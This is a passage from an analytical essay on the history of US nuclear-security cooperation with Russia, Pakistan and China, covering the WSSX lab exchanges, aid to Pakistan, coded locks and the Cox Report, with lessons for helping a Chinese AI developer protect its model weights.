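American fences and computers could have freed Russian money for missiles, even though Washington mostly supplied equipment and not cash, but only if Russia would otherwise have bought the security itself. In the 1990s it probably would not have bought most of it. The WSSX agreement provided for a Russian financial contribution from the start, but Olga Vorontsova of Sarov said that economic conditions in that decade prevented it. A government that could not pay its share of a modest exchange was unlikely to build a national inventory system.

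The reply is weaker for later years. Installation of the inventory system began only in 2000, as the Russian economy was recovering. By 2013 Russia was ready to pay for its own warhead protection, so some of the American money spent between those years may have covered things Russia would have bought anyway.

American help also supported the people who maintained Russia's weapons. Ryabev said openly that joint work on computing and physics had benefited scientists responsible for the Russian stockpile. Washington accepted this. A March 1996 presidential directive aimed, among other things, to sustain the scientific competence of the people responsible for both countries' arsenals. Without that support, unpaid weapons scientists would have been looking for work. While Ilkaev was in the United States, his embassy faxed him a news story about Russian weapons scientists who had been taken off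 a plane, apparently bound for North Korea.

Washington set limits on what it shared. It approved the inventory system at missile bases only after long analysis to make sure the system would not help Russia manage deployed warheads. It also refused to supply modern high-speed computers. Mikhailov had left a meeting with the American energy secretary believing the computers were on their way, but the State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer. The refusal caused resentment for years.

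### How the cooperation ended

WSSX lasted for two five-year terms and expired in 2005, and the laboratories finished their remaining projects by 2009. Several Americans at Hecker's roundtable blamed its end on a loss of focus. From about 2000 the programme had more money and more laboratories, and its subjects spread from security into arms control and proof of dismantlement. These more sensitive subjects made the Russian authorities uneasy. Voznyuk said that the authorities rejected a proposal to model dismantling on computers, and that in 2003 politicians told his laboratory to sign no new contracts. When the two sides tried to revive the agreement, American requests for extra documents on intellectual property and liability for accident damage delayed the talks.

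Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice-president who had funded the first seminars, thought that Washington had also wasted money and that companies and former officials had exploited the programme for personal gain. He believed this encouraged Russia's security service to take a harder line. Mission creep and bad management probably did hasten the laboratory programme's end, but the larger Nunn-Lugar programme also had trouble, for reasons that better management could not easily have removed. Moscow began trying to leave it in August 2012. Digges (2013) reported for the environmental group Bellona that Russian officials complained it gave Americans access to too many military secrets, objected to its liability terms and were tired of Russia looking like a charity case.

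The agreement expired in June 2013. Bellona reported that the two governments had signed a replacement days earlier under an existing multilateral accord, which had mainly served work on spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste. The replacement did not cover warhead protection. Russia would "now take full responsibility", according to an American government statement in Scoop's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (2013) reported that the signing came amid disputes over Syria, missile defence and adoptions. Russia annexed Crimea the next year. The Trialogue's *The Expiration of New Start* says that more than half a century of joint efforts at strategic arms control had ended by February 2026, when the New START treaty limiting long-range weapons expired.

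### A weak Russia and a strong rival

Russia in the 1990s was poor and afraid of losing control of its weapons. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admitted that curiosity and material interest first motivated his institute, and that "even modest contracts were a great help". Voznyuk disagreed that money was the main motive. Each may be right about his own laboratory, but Russian officials tolerated less American access as their budgets recovered, which suggests that Barmakov's account better fits the programme as a whole.

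A Chinese laboratory would start roughly where Russia stood in 2012, able to pay for its own security and wary of foreigners looking at its defences. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China now has some of the world's most modern nuclear research facilities and is becoming a near-peer of the United States and Russia as a weapons state. An offer that treats China as an aid recipient would probably fail sooner than Nunn-Lugar did.

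Some of the cooperation did not depend on Russian weakness. In 1988, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower, Soviet and American scientists found a way to measure each other's explosions while protecting secrets. Avrorin and White, who had both worked on that experiment or the talks behind it, met as counterparts again in 1993. RAND has drawn a similar lesson for AI from the Cold War talks on nuclear locks, that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Vorontsova said WSSX had shown that sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship".

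The 1988 experiment is an imperfect precedent, though, because its purpose was to check the size of explosions, and it did not make either side's weapons harder to steal. Each side also received the same access it gave. The United States helped with security on the scale of the inventory system only after the Soviet collapse, so the Russian case includes no example of it giving that kind of help to a rival at full strength.

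A strong rival would also want something different in return. Russia accepted fences, containers and contracts partly because it could not afford them. It also asked for advanced computers and was disappointed. Chinese developers can afford their own security equipment. They might instead want advanced chips in exchange for opening their security arrangements to Americans, but Washington already restricts those chips.

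## Help with fences but not with locks: Pakistan

American officials drew on their Russian experience when they began secretly helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons after September 2001. They supplied fences, helicopters and training but withheld PALs, the coded locks whose principle other Americans had explained to Moscow forty years earlier. Pakistan did not want an American lock inside its warheads.

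### Why the arsenal worried Washington

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, after about 25 years of secret work. In October 1999 the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, seized power in a coup. A friend of the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis argued in a newspaper that year that the coup showed why the United States should declassify basic information about PALs (Lewis 2007, *No PALs For Paks*). Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who once directed arms control for the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the arsenal, has written that no transfer of power in Pakistan since its founder's death had been orderly (see Khan 2012, *Pakistan*, for the history).

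The attacks of September 2001 made the question urgent. News spread that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, had met Osama bin Laden that summer. Luongo and Salik report in *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security* that both men admitted speaking to him but denied giving away anything sensitive. The United States was also about to invade Afghanistan, and some American officials feared that the Taliban would then go looking for Pakistan's weapons. After visiting Islamabad that December, Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002) warned in *Report on Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* that support for the Taliban within Pakistani society and the confrontation with India might together seriously affect the nuclear situation. In 2004 the world learned that the metallurgist A.Q. Khan had run a network selling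 Pakistani nuclear technology to buyers including Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Mahmood, Majeed and A.Q. Khan were all insiders, and none of them was trying to set off a bomb, so a coded lock would not have stopped them. In *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (2009), Feroz Khan traces the weak oversight of insiders to the programme's early years, when its managers feared Indian air strikes and foreign spies. The managers protected the scientists' independence and had no authority to question their motives. Pakistan needed better checks on its staff more urgently than locks.

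### What the money bought

The fullest account of the American programme is *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a New York Times report by Sanger and Broad (2007). The newspaper had known the details for more than three years but withheld them at the Bush administration's request. The administration had spent almost $100 million over six years, just under one per cent of known American aid to Pakistan in that period. Much of it went on fencing, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material that left secure areas. The Americans also provided helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors, trained Pakistanis in the United States, and paid for a training centre in Pakistan that was far behind schedule.

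Luongo and Salik add export controls, transport security and personnel screening to the list of subjects. Personnel screening dealt directly with the insider problem. Pakistan adapted lessons from the American screening system and began checking the family, education and political affiliations of people in sensitive jobs and renewing their clearances every two years.

Pakistan was often unwilling to show American officials how or where it used their equipment, because that could have revealed where its weapons were and how much bomb fuel it was making. A former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". The Americans had especially little access to the laboratories that enriched uranium, including the one named after A.Q. Khan. A fence can protect a site that no American has seen, but helicopters and night-vision goggles are useful to any army,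 and Pakistan's army faced India. Nobody outside Pakistan could rule out that some of the equipment had gone to other units.

Senior American officials nevertheless said the arsenal was secure. Two intelligence assessments that November had concluded it was safe under the conditions at the time, and the Arms Control Association records similar assurances from President Obama and his officials from 2009 on. Officials also had a diplomatic reason to express confidence in an ally.

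Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office said the Times had given a "distorted picture". The Foreign Office described the cooperation as learning from other countries' best practices within clear red lines, and called the training rudimentary and the equipment basic. The two accounts probably err in opposite directions, because officials in Washington wanted credit for the programme and officials in Islamabad wanted to look independent. In both accounts, the help stopped short of the weapons.

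### Why Washington kept the locks back

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its 1998 nuclear tests and after September 2001. Nuclear scientists in the government favoured sharing them, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would be illegal.

Part of the legal objection came from Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It bars the nuclear powers that the treaty recognises from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any non-nuclear state in any way to make or acquire them. Because the treaty recognises only states that tested a bomb before 1967, Pakistan still counted as a non-nuclear state after its 1998 nuclear tests. The prohibition applied even though Pakistan had never joined the treaty, because it binds the state giving the help.

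A lock for an existing warhead does not obviously help a state make one, but engineers who fit a lock deep inside a weapon may learn something about firing circuits that improves the next weapon. George Bunn, a lawyer who helped draft the treaty, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the text is unclear on such assistance. He was more confident that other rules forbade it, and thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, would never approve it.

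American law was a further obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design and use of nuclear weapons as restricted data, which officials may share with foreign governments only under narrow exceptions. Feroz Khan notes that the law makes an exception for sharing locks with the treaty's recognised nuclear states, but Pakistan was not one of them.

These rules do not fully explain what the government did. According to Sanger and Broad, a legal analysis found that even protective gear for Pakistan's weapons programme would break both international and American law, yet the government still supplied fences. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) describes a distinction that may explain why. The government could often supply equipment that had some use outside nuclear weapons, but not equipment useful only in a weapon, even if its purpose was safety.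 That would allow fencing, which can go round any building, but not a PAL, which has no use outside a bomb.

Some officials would have objected even if the law had allowed the transfer, because they feared that a PAL would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Clinton administration had withheld PALs from China for the same reason in the 1990s, although the treaty recognised China as a nuclear state. This suggests that the fear of disclosure could block a transfer even without a legal barrier.

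American officials also feared seeming to reward proliferation. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped that Pakistan would give up its weapons. Help with the warheads would have suggested to Islamabad, and to other governments considering a bomb, that Washington would punish a new nuclear state for a while and then assist it. The Bush administration gave up hope of disarming Pakistan, but Steve Coll, who had reported on the programme for The New Yorker, told CJR that some of its officials did not want to look careless about the treaty while the American case against Iran depended on it.

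Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had helped to start the PAL programme, thought that withholding the locks made the world more dangerous. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. He cared most about preventing unauthorised use once a country had a weapon, while the diplomats were also thinking about countries that did not yet have one, such as Iran. His argument is strong for Pakistan after 1998, because the prospect of receiving PALs is unlikely to persuade a government to build a bomb. He also said it was "nonsense" that the technology was too secret to share. His dismissal is more justified for the coded switch than for its protection against tampering.

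Declassifying the basics, as proposed in 1999, would have avoided several of these difficulties. Pakistan could have read the information without accepting anything from Washington, much as Soviet officials could read about PALs in an American magazine.

### What Pakistan suspected

Pakistani officials suspected that an American PAL might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. A buyer cannot easily tell whether the supplier has kept a way to block the weapon. When Russia had similar worries about American database software, its specialists read the code before using it. To check a PAL, Pakistani engineers would have had to take it apart, which could have revealed the protective design that Washington wanted to keep secret.

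Installing a PAL would also have exposed Pakistan's secrets. In *Interview with Brig Feroz Hassan Khan* (Singh, 2005), Khan said that the recipient would have to share its weapon design and explain how the system worked, and that no country would do this. Many Pakistani officers already suspected that the real purpose of the American programme was to learn how to find their arsenal and, if necessary, disable it.

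Americans gave them some reason to think so. On the day the New York Times described the secret aid, it also published an opinion article by Frederick Kagan and Michael O'Hanlon. Luongo and Salik cite this article in discussing the suggestion that the United States was planning to "secure" Pakistan's nuclear assets if order broke down. They say such planning was not part of the two governments' talks, and warn that Pakistan would be very wary of continuing if it became an official priority. Feroz Khan writes that press reports of this kind convinced Pakistanis that they had to protect the programme "as much from allies as from hostile groups". *Defending the Arsenal* (Hersh, 2009) quotes an unnamed Pakistani official who said that nobody would give up total control of the weapons even after a coup, and asked why Americans were not afraid of India's.

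Accepting help was also politically awkward. Musharraf faced an anti-American opposition that was sometimes violent. In his memoir, he complains of "immense pressure" from Washington over the arsenal but does not mention American equipment or training. When an interviewer asked about them, he said he did not know the details and that Pakistan allowed no foreign intrusion in its facilities. An American-designed lock inside each warhead would have been hard to reconcile with that claim.

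Feroz Khan has described how Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, offered Musharraf help with nuclear security in 2001. The Strategic Plans Division accepted training but declined technology that it considered intrusive or a threat to secrecy. It was interested in other countries' security methods and in detectors for ports, airports and border crossings. Khan thought that Pakistan was unlikely to accept foreign sensors at its sensitive sites but might install them on bridges over the Indus river system, where they could detect stolen material in transit. He also wanted the Americans to explain their own failures, such as the theft of classified documents from Los Alamos in 2006 and the 2007 flight in which a bomber crew mistakenly carried nuclear warheads across the United States.

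His claim that Pakistan took only training is hard to reconcile with the equipment Sanger and Broad list. He may have meant that it accepted nothing for the weapons themselves. As a former official of the division, he also had reason to play down American involvement.

The fifth premise is that the rival would believe the offer and accept it. Pakistan accepted American help for years, but only with equipment that did not have to touch its weapons or reveal their locations. The help does not seem to have made its officers more trusting. Secret aid could do little to change public opinion, and talk of seizing the weapons would have undermined almost any gesture. Still, if $100 million of practical help did not persuade a formal ally, an American developer should not expect advice on access controls to persuade Beijing. A Chinese laboratory might welcome advice on guarding its buildings and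 screening its staff. But it would probably treat American software or hardware on the machines that hold its weights as Pakistan treated the PAL, especially since Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain hidden controls.

### Pakistan's own locks

Pakistan says it fitted code locks anyway. Samar Mubarakmand, who led the team that carried out the 1998 tests, told a television interviewer in 2004 that every warhead had one. General Khalid Kidwai, the head of the Strategic Plans Division, confirmed publicly in November 2006 that Pakistan used PALs.

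Sources disagree about how much Pakistan learned about permissive action links (PALs) from Americans. NBC News reported in 2004 that the United States was helping Pakistan to develop authorisation codes. Robert Windrem, who produced that report, later told CJR that the two countries had held "table top" discussions on how PALs work. Lewis took the Times report as definitive proof that the United States had not shared the technology. Windrem and Lewis could both be right, because the Times distinguished between sharing ideas and sharing technologies. A Stimson Center account of the American assistance mentions technical measures to prevent unauthorised or accidental use, which would fit talks about how PALs work. Windrem argued that any country able to build a nuclear weapon could easily make a PAL. That is plausible only for the simpler kinds, and outsiders do not know which kind Pakistan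 has.

Another argument against sharing PALs also applies to home-made locks. Feroz Khan told Singh that a PAL is mainly a device for deployed weapons, and that it makes them easier to use as well as to control. In 2007 Pakistan had about 60 warheads and reportedly stored them unassembled, with the nuclear core apart from the explosives and both apart from the missiles and aircraft (Kerr and Nikitin 2007, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*). A lock adds little to weapons stored this way, because a thief would most want the core and could take it without a code. A lock becomes valuable once soldiers assemble the weapons and move them out of storage. Some Americans had objected in the Soviet case that trusted locks encourage a country to keep its weapons readier for use. That objection is more serious for a new nuclear state next door to its main enemy. According to *Pakistan's Strategic Thinking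 and the Role of Nuclear Weapons*, a study published by Sandia National Laboratories, India and Pakistan only narrowly avoided full-scale war in 1999 and 2002.

The reply is that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis with or without locks. Kidwai has said it could do so very quickly. New Age Islam's *Nuclear-armed Jihadis* (2009) reproduces an article in which David Sanger reported American fears that militants might provoke a confrontation with India so that the Pakistani army would move tactical weapons towards the front, where they would be easier to seize. Officials told him they feared this had been one motive for the attacks on Mumbai in November 2008. If militants did capture an assembled weapon, a lock might be the only thing left to stop them from using it.

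Pakistan's record counts somewhat against the idea that locks lead a country to keep its weapons readier for use. Pakistan claimed to have fitted locks by 2004, and in 2009 Feroz Khan wrote that it still kept warheads separate from their delivery systems in peacetime. But both claims come from Pakistani officials or former officials, and peacetime storage is weak evidence of what the army would do if India mobilised.

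## China's requests for help and the collapse of laboratory cooperation

Unlike Pakistan, China asked the United States for help with coded locks. In the early 1980s, its weapons scientists approached Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director, but Washington refused. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together on nuclear security in the 1990s, until a political controversy over Chinese espionage ended the work in 1999. The remaining contact is through civilian institutes and unofficial experts.

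### A request from the test site

Agnew left Los Alamos in 1979 to run General Atomics, an American nuclear company. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai whose ties to the Chinese bomb programme were then little known, invited him to give a talk. Hecker's account mentions both 1980 and 1982, which refer to two separate trips. In a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew dated the Shanghai talk to 1980 or 1981 and said he went back two years later, on condition that he could see Lop Nur, the desert site where China tested its weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020) also dates the Lop Nur visit to 1982.

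He travelled as a private citizen. He walked through the test tunnels, watched crews drilling, and answered most questions about American weapons by saying he didn't remember. His hosts were also interested in PALs, and he took their request for help back to Washington.

According to Hecker, Agnew said that Department of Energy officials refused because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. In the 2005 interview, Agnew says only that "we refused to help them". He mentions the treaty when describing a conversation that year with Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Brooks told him that government lawyers had ruled out helping India and Pakistan. Officials may have used the same argument about China two decades earlier, or Agnew or Hecker may have confused the two refusals.

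If officials did cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1982, their argument was weak. The treaty's ban on helping other states make or acquire weapons does not cover states that tested a bomb before 1967, and China tested its first in October 1964. China did not join the treaty until 1992, but that did not change its status under this rule. The ban on transferring weapons or control over them did not apply either, because giving China a lock whose codes it set itself would transfer neither. The treaty argument, which caused real difficulty over Pakistan, therefore hardly applied to China.

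Secrecy was a better reason than the treaty for refusing. Agnew insisted that the technology was unclassified at the time, but officials in 1982 may already have had the fear of disclosure that later guided the Clinton administration, and may have found the treaty easier to cite.

China's weapons seem to have lacked such devices. In 1990 Danny Stillman, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, asked the director of the institute that measured China's nuclear tests whether anything in the weapons prevented unauthorised use. The director replied that designers had not considered terrorism and that Chinese discipline ruled out unauthorised use, though he agreed that the policy needed to change. In 1994 Los Alamos specialists suspected that Russia might since have helped China with PALs.

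### From Los Alamos to Mianyang

American laboratories were already helping China with civilian nuclear security. In 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The laboratories then began training Chinese specialists to measure and track such material. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at the Los Alamos or Brookhaven laboratories, and they became the core of China's own nuclear material accounting system.

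Contact between the weapons programmes grew from Yang's introductions. In February 1994 he brought five visitors to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included General Qian Shaojun of China's defence science commission and Hu Side, who soon took charge of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapons laboratory. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site because Americans had toured Lop Nur in 1990, but the Department of Energy did not approve.

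Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, went to China the next month to find out whether its nuclear materials were in the same kind of danger as Russia's. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre in Beijing, he found security practices "lax or non-existent". He did not see the turmoil he had expected. China's problems were years of isolation and a shortage of expertise.

In June he took a proposal to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy. According to the proposal, China had built its arsenal for reliability and relied on careful handling for safety. The weapons did not appear to be one-point safe, so an accidental detonation of the explosive at a single point might produce a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. The proposal also described Chinese overtures about cooperation on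 weapon safety and security. Curtis supported it, and in late July Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, authorised scientific contacts between the laboratories.

Yang advised that if the Americans came as scientists, they could deal directly with Hu and the Academy, but if they came as officials, they would have to go through the defence commission. There should be "no mixing". The advice was practical because the Academy's director could approve foreign scientific visits on his own signature.

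In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the Academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. That week, without their knowledge, China tested a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since written that the test was used to prove the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. The hosts had told the Americans that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. This was probably true but incomplete, because the test series that ended in 1996 gave China smaller, lighter warheads as well as safer, insensitive explosives. A weapons laboratory that works on safety usually works on performance too, so an outsider who helps with one cannot easily avoid helping with the other.

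The Chinese hosts listed eight subjects for cooperation, including lasers, shock waves, accelerators and computational physics. Only one concerned nuclear proliferation and the safeguarding of materials. The Americans cared most about safeguards, but Hecker recommended beginning with basic science, as his laboratory had in Russia, and working up to weapon safety once the two sides trusted each other.

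Yang had advised the scientists to keep their programme separate from official business, but Washington's oversight in effect made it official. The State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies reviewed the laboratories' contacts to make sure they served American policy towards China. The officials worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Department of Energy then brought in more of its own laboratories, China brought in civilian institutes, and the American weapons scientists lost the close ties they had built at Mianyang.

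Limiting the programme to guarding nuclear materials was sensible if the aim was to avoid giving anything away, but it left most people at the Academy with little reason to take part. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related subjects.

Work still went ahead, though slowly. The two sides' steering groups began meeting in 1995, workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The first two years included five large workshops. The main achievement came in June 1998, when specialists from both countries spent a week at the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing showing Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine guarding, control and accounting in one system. People at Los Alamos planned to follow it with joint work on export controls, the verification of a test ban and, eventually, the safety of weapons.

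### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee's findings on the companies held up fairly well, and Loral later paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million over violations of export rules. In October 1998 the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories.

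The new material went back to 1995, when a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead, and some information about six others. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's head of counterintelligence, who became one of the committee's most important witnesses, believed that spying and lax security at the laboratories explained the loss. In its classified report, completed in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use elements of it in its next long-range missiles. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*).

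On 6 March the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, for serious security violations. Prosecutors charged him that December with copying large amounts of restricted weapons information to an insecure computer. They never charged him with giving any of it to China, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker, who had run the laboratory for much of Lee's time there, nonetheless calls his security violations egregious.

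In September 2000 the newspaper's editors admitted that their coverage had been too trusting of government sources and should have pressed harder on the weaknesses of the FBI's investigation. Scholars at Stanford had already criticised the Cox Report for making alarming claims without showing how much China had learned from spying and how much from published work.

The most careful assessment came from a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads, and that this had probably helped Chinese designers concentrate on the approaches that worked. The panel thought they had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. It saw no evidence that the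 thefts had yet changed the missiles China deployed. It also asked the government to weigh the risks of laboratory contacts against their value for weapon safety, command and control, and nonproliferation.

The panel's findings do not refute the espionage allegation, but they do not tie it to the laboratory programme either. The informant brought his documents in 1995, before the workshops began, so the information in them cannot have come from the workshops. Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since at least 1988 and might have learned something useful in conversation, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

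Few people in Washington made these distinctions in the spring of 1999. Congress and the agencies discouraged contact, and China broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories. This ended the Academy's partnership with the Americans, which was meant to make China's nuclear materials safer. The Academy's work with Russia's weapons institutes, which began in 1992, continued, and in June 2020 its president wrote to them about their ongoing cooperation. As far as Hecker can tell from Russian sources, that work has been mostly about weapons science and has had little to do with security.

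### Two conditions for starting again

By late 2003 relations between the governments had improved. Linton Brooks wrote to General Qian offering to resume cooperation. Hu Side told Hecker that Qian wanted a second letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both sides.

Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get the Bush administration to agree that the work had been legal and beneficial. Officials agreed that it had been legal, but the Cox Report had convinced too many of them that only China had gained. Brooks finally said that the Chinese would have to get over it. Barack Obama supported resuming laboratory exchanges as a candidate in 2008, but his administration would not put Qian's conditions in writing either.

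Qian's demand concerned wording, but according to Hu, the Cox Report had hurt the Chinese scientists personally. Chinese media repeated its claims, and much of the public came to believe that the country's most honoured weapons scientists owed their success to theft. Even the scientists' friends and relatives seemed to believe it. The government held a gala to give the scientists medals.

The same could happen to engineers at a Chinese AI developer. If they accepted American advice on protecting their model weights and later produced an excellent model, American politicians might accuse them of stealing it, and some Chinese readers would believe the accusation. The Americans who gave the advice could do little to prevent this, since the accusers would be other Americans. Qian and Hu learned to worry about such later accusations, while Russian officers worried about what the Americans would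 see.

### What carried on

Cooperation on civilian nuclear security recovered sooner, because China let its civilian institutes work with the American laboratories while the Academy mostly stayed out. In 2005 specialists held another demonstration of material protection at the Institute of Atomic Energy. Before the 2008 Olympics they removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites and upgraded protection at 11 facilities near the venues. Those 11 facilities together held 7 million curies of radioactive material.

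The largest product of this period was the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, about 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. At the first Nuclear Security Summit, in 2010, China promised to build a national training centre, and in January 2011 China and the United States agreed to build it together. It opened in March 2016 and is run by a Chinese state body, the State Nuclear Security Technology Center. According to Thorpe, a fellow writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, the centre trains staff from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to armed attacks and intercept smugglers. It is the closest parallel between the United States and China to the fences and inventories that the United States supplied to Russia, though China also invested heavily in it.

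Stanford University brought the weapons scientists back into discussions through workshops in Beijing, which its researchers held from 2014 with analysts from the Academy and other Chinese institutes. To avoid sensitive technology, such as how a detector worked, participants described how a terrorist might obtain and move radioactive material, modelled the attack and considered what a defence would have to do. Brandt and Hecker explain that this avoided most of the American concern about losing intellectual property. It also suited China, which could by then build any security system it thought essential and so would gain most from clearer ideas about the threat.

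When nuclear terrorism came up in 2004, the Chinese participants said it was a foreign problem. American accounts of the September 2001 attacks, and of material the Soviets had left at their test site in Kazakhstan, helped change their minds. Workshops between 2014 and 2016 covered smuggling, dirty bombs and tracing the origin of nuclear material. The participants then held tabletop exercises on radiological terrorism, and later discussed North Korea's nuclear programme. Most meetings took place in China because it had tightly restricted its experts' foreign travel since 2013. The pandemic halted the meetings in early 2020.

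Official engagement on nuclear security has since lapsed, which NTI blames on strategic competition between the two countries. The remaining regular channel is a Track II dialogue, in which experts have met several times since 2018 without formally representing their governments. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the state body that runs the Center of Excellence hosted a round at the centre.

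The participants discussed using AI to detect intruders and keep track of nuclear material, and the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear facilities. They agreed that people should stay involved in every decision that AI supports at these facilities. They also discussed how to protect new kinds of small reactor and argued that states should never attack civilian nuclear plants. Thorpe thinks the dialogue shows that plenty of agreement remains, but writes that the governments would find it extremely difficult to build a joint centre today. In 2020 Brad Roberts, an American nuclear strategist, found that similar unofficial talks had helped each side understand the other's doctrines and fears, but had neither produced lasting policy changes nor done much to reduce mistrust.

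### Better security or better spying

Hecker believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He has visited the country about 40 times in 30 years, and his evidence on the civilian side is strong. In 1994 he saw almost no security at the Institute of Atomic Energy, and he later saw a great deal. China's growing wealth and its work with the International Atomic Energy Agency must account for some of the change. He is less consistent about the weapons complex, which worried him most. He thinks its sites learned from the civilian institutes, but he also writes that Americans cannot be sure how much the complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it after 1999. His claim that security improved there is largely an inference.

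Pan makes a broader case that nuclear engagement benefited both countries and global security. By contrast, New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* says China's civilian nuclear industry grew in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, through both lawful trade and theft. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting research collaborations feed China's military rise. Hecker accepts that spying helped China, and his critics can accept that guards and inventories improved, but they disagree over how much China's nuclear rise owes to foreign secrets. Hecker calls the weapons programme primarily an indigenous effort, but he also writes that public evidence cannot settle how much the stolen design information helped it.

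Agnew thought that China learned mostly from what Americans published. When he heard that a parachute had failed in a Chinese test, he mailed his contacts the standard annual handbook on parachutes. They replied that it was last year's edition and that they already had the new one.

American visitors also gathered information. Agnew brought rock samples back from Lop Nur so that Los Alamos could work out how the ground carried the shock of an explosion. He asked everyone he met to write down their name and where they had studied, which he said was very useful to the people monitoring China's programme. Three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in 1990 worked in intelligence, and three members of the party independently counted their steps along a tunnel to measure its length, which gives a clue to the size of the explosions inside it.

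Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control specialist, has noted that China knew the Americans were collecting intelligence. Two of the 1990 visitors recalled incidents that support this in an interview with Los Alamos National Laboratory. A Chinese general noticed one of them pacing out the tunnel and offered to tell him how long it was. At dinner, the hosts jokingly asked the Energy Department's head of intelligence what he did for a living. Both visitors thought China wanted them to go home and report how capable its weapons programme was. One of them, Terry Hawkins, returned with the Los Alamos delegation in October 1994 to speak about nonproliferation, so the laboratory programme began with an intelligence specialist on the American side as well.

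Each side could therefore treat the contacts as a trade, letting the other look around in return for the same access. This worked while both governments kept quiet about it. The Cox committee described only what China got from the trade, which made the Americans look naive.

The trade may still have favoured China, for a reason that espionage investigations tend to miss. Hecker came to think that the visitors were less interested in any particular secret than in how American laboratories recruited and trained scientists and tested computer models against experiments. The Academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, with large research facilities and a graduate school, although it learned much of this from scientists who had studied in the United States and little from the laboratory programme. Hecker offers this account as a defence of the exchanges, because it suggests that China did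 not build its arsenal mainly on stolen blueprints. But someone worried about Chinese military power might fear a well-run weapons laboratory more than a stolen blueprint, because blueprints go out of date.

Help with protecting model weights would involve the same kind of learning. To advise a Chinese developer well, an American engineer would have to explain how a laboratory divides its work so that few people need access to the weights, how it checks those who have access, and how much inconvenience researchers will accept before they find ways around the rules. This knowledge of how to run a large AI laboratory securely is not a model or a trade secret in the usual sense, but a rival could use it for more than preventing theft.

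## Which weight-protection measures could be handed over

Helping a Chinese developer guard its model weights could mean sending it a document, training its staff, selling it chips or advising on building design. The case for offering such help assumes that it can be given without giving away the technology it protects, making the rival more capable or exposing the giver's own defences. That may be possible with a document but not with a chip. The US government drew a similar line with nuclear weapons when it publicised the principle of the coded lock but kept the advanced versions secret.

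### Why some nuclear safeguards crossed borders

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who compared the Soviet, Russian, Chinese and Pakistani cases, explains their outcomes by the complexity of the technology. A simple safeguard, such as the early coded switch, can be shared as an idea. Sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together, close to things that neither government wants the other to see.

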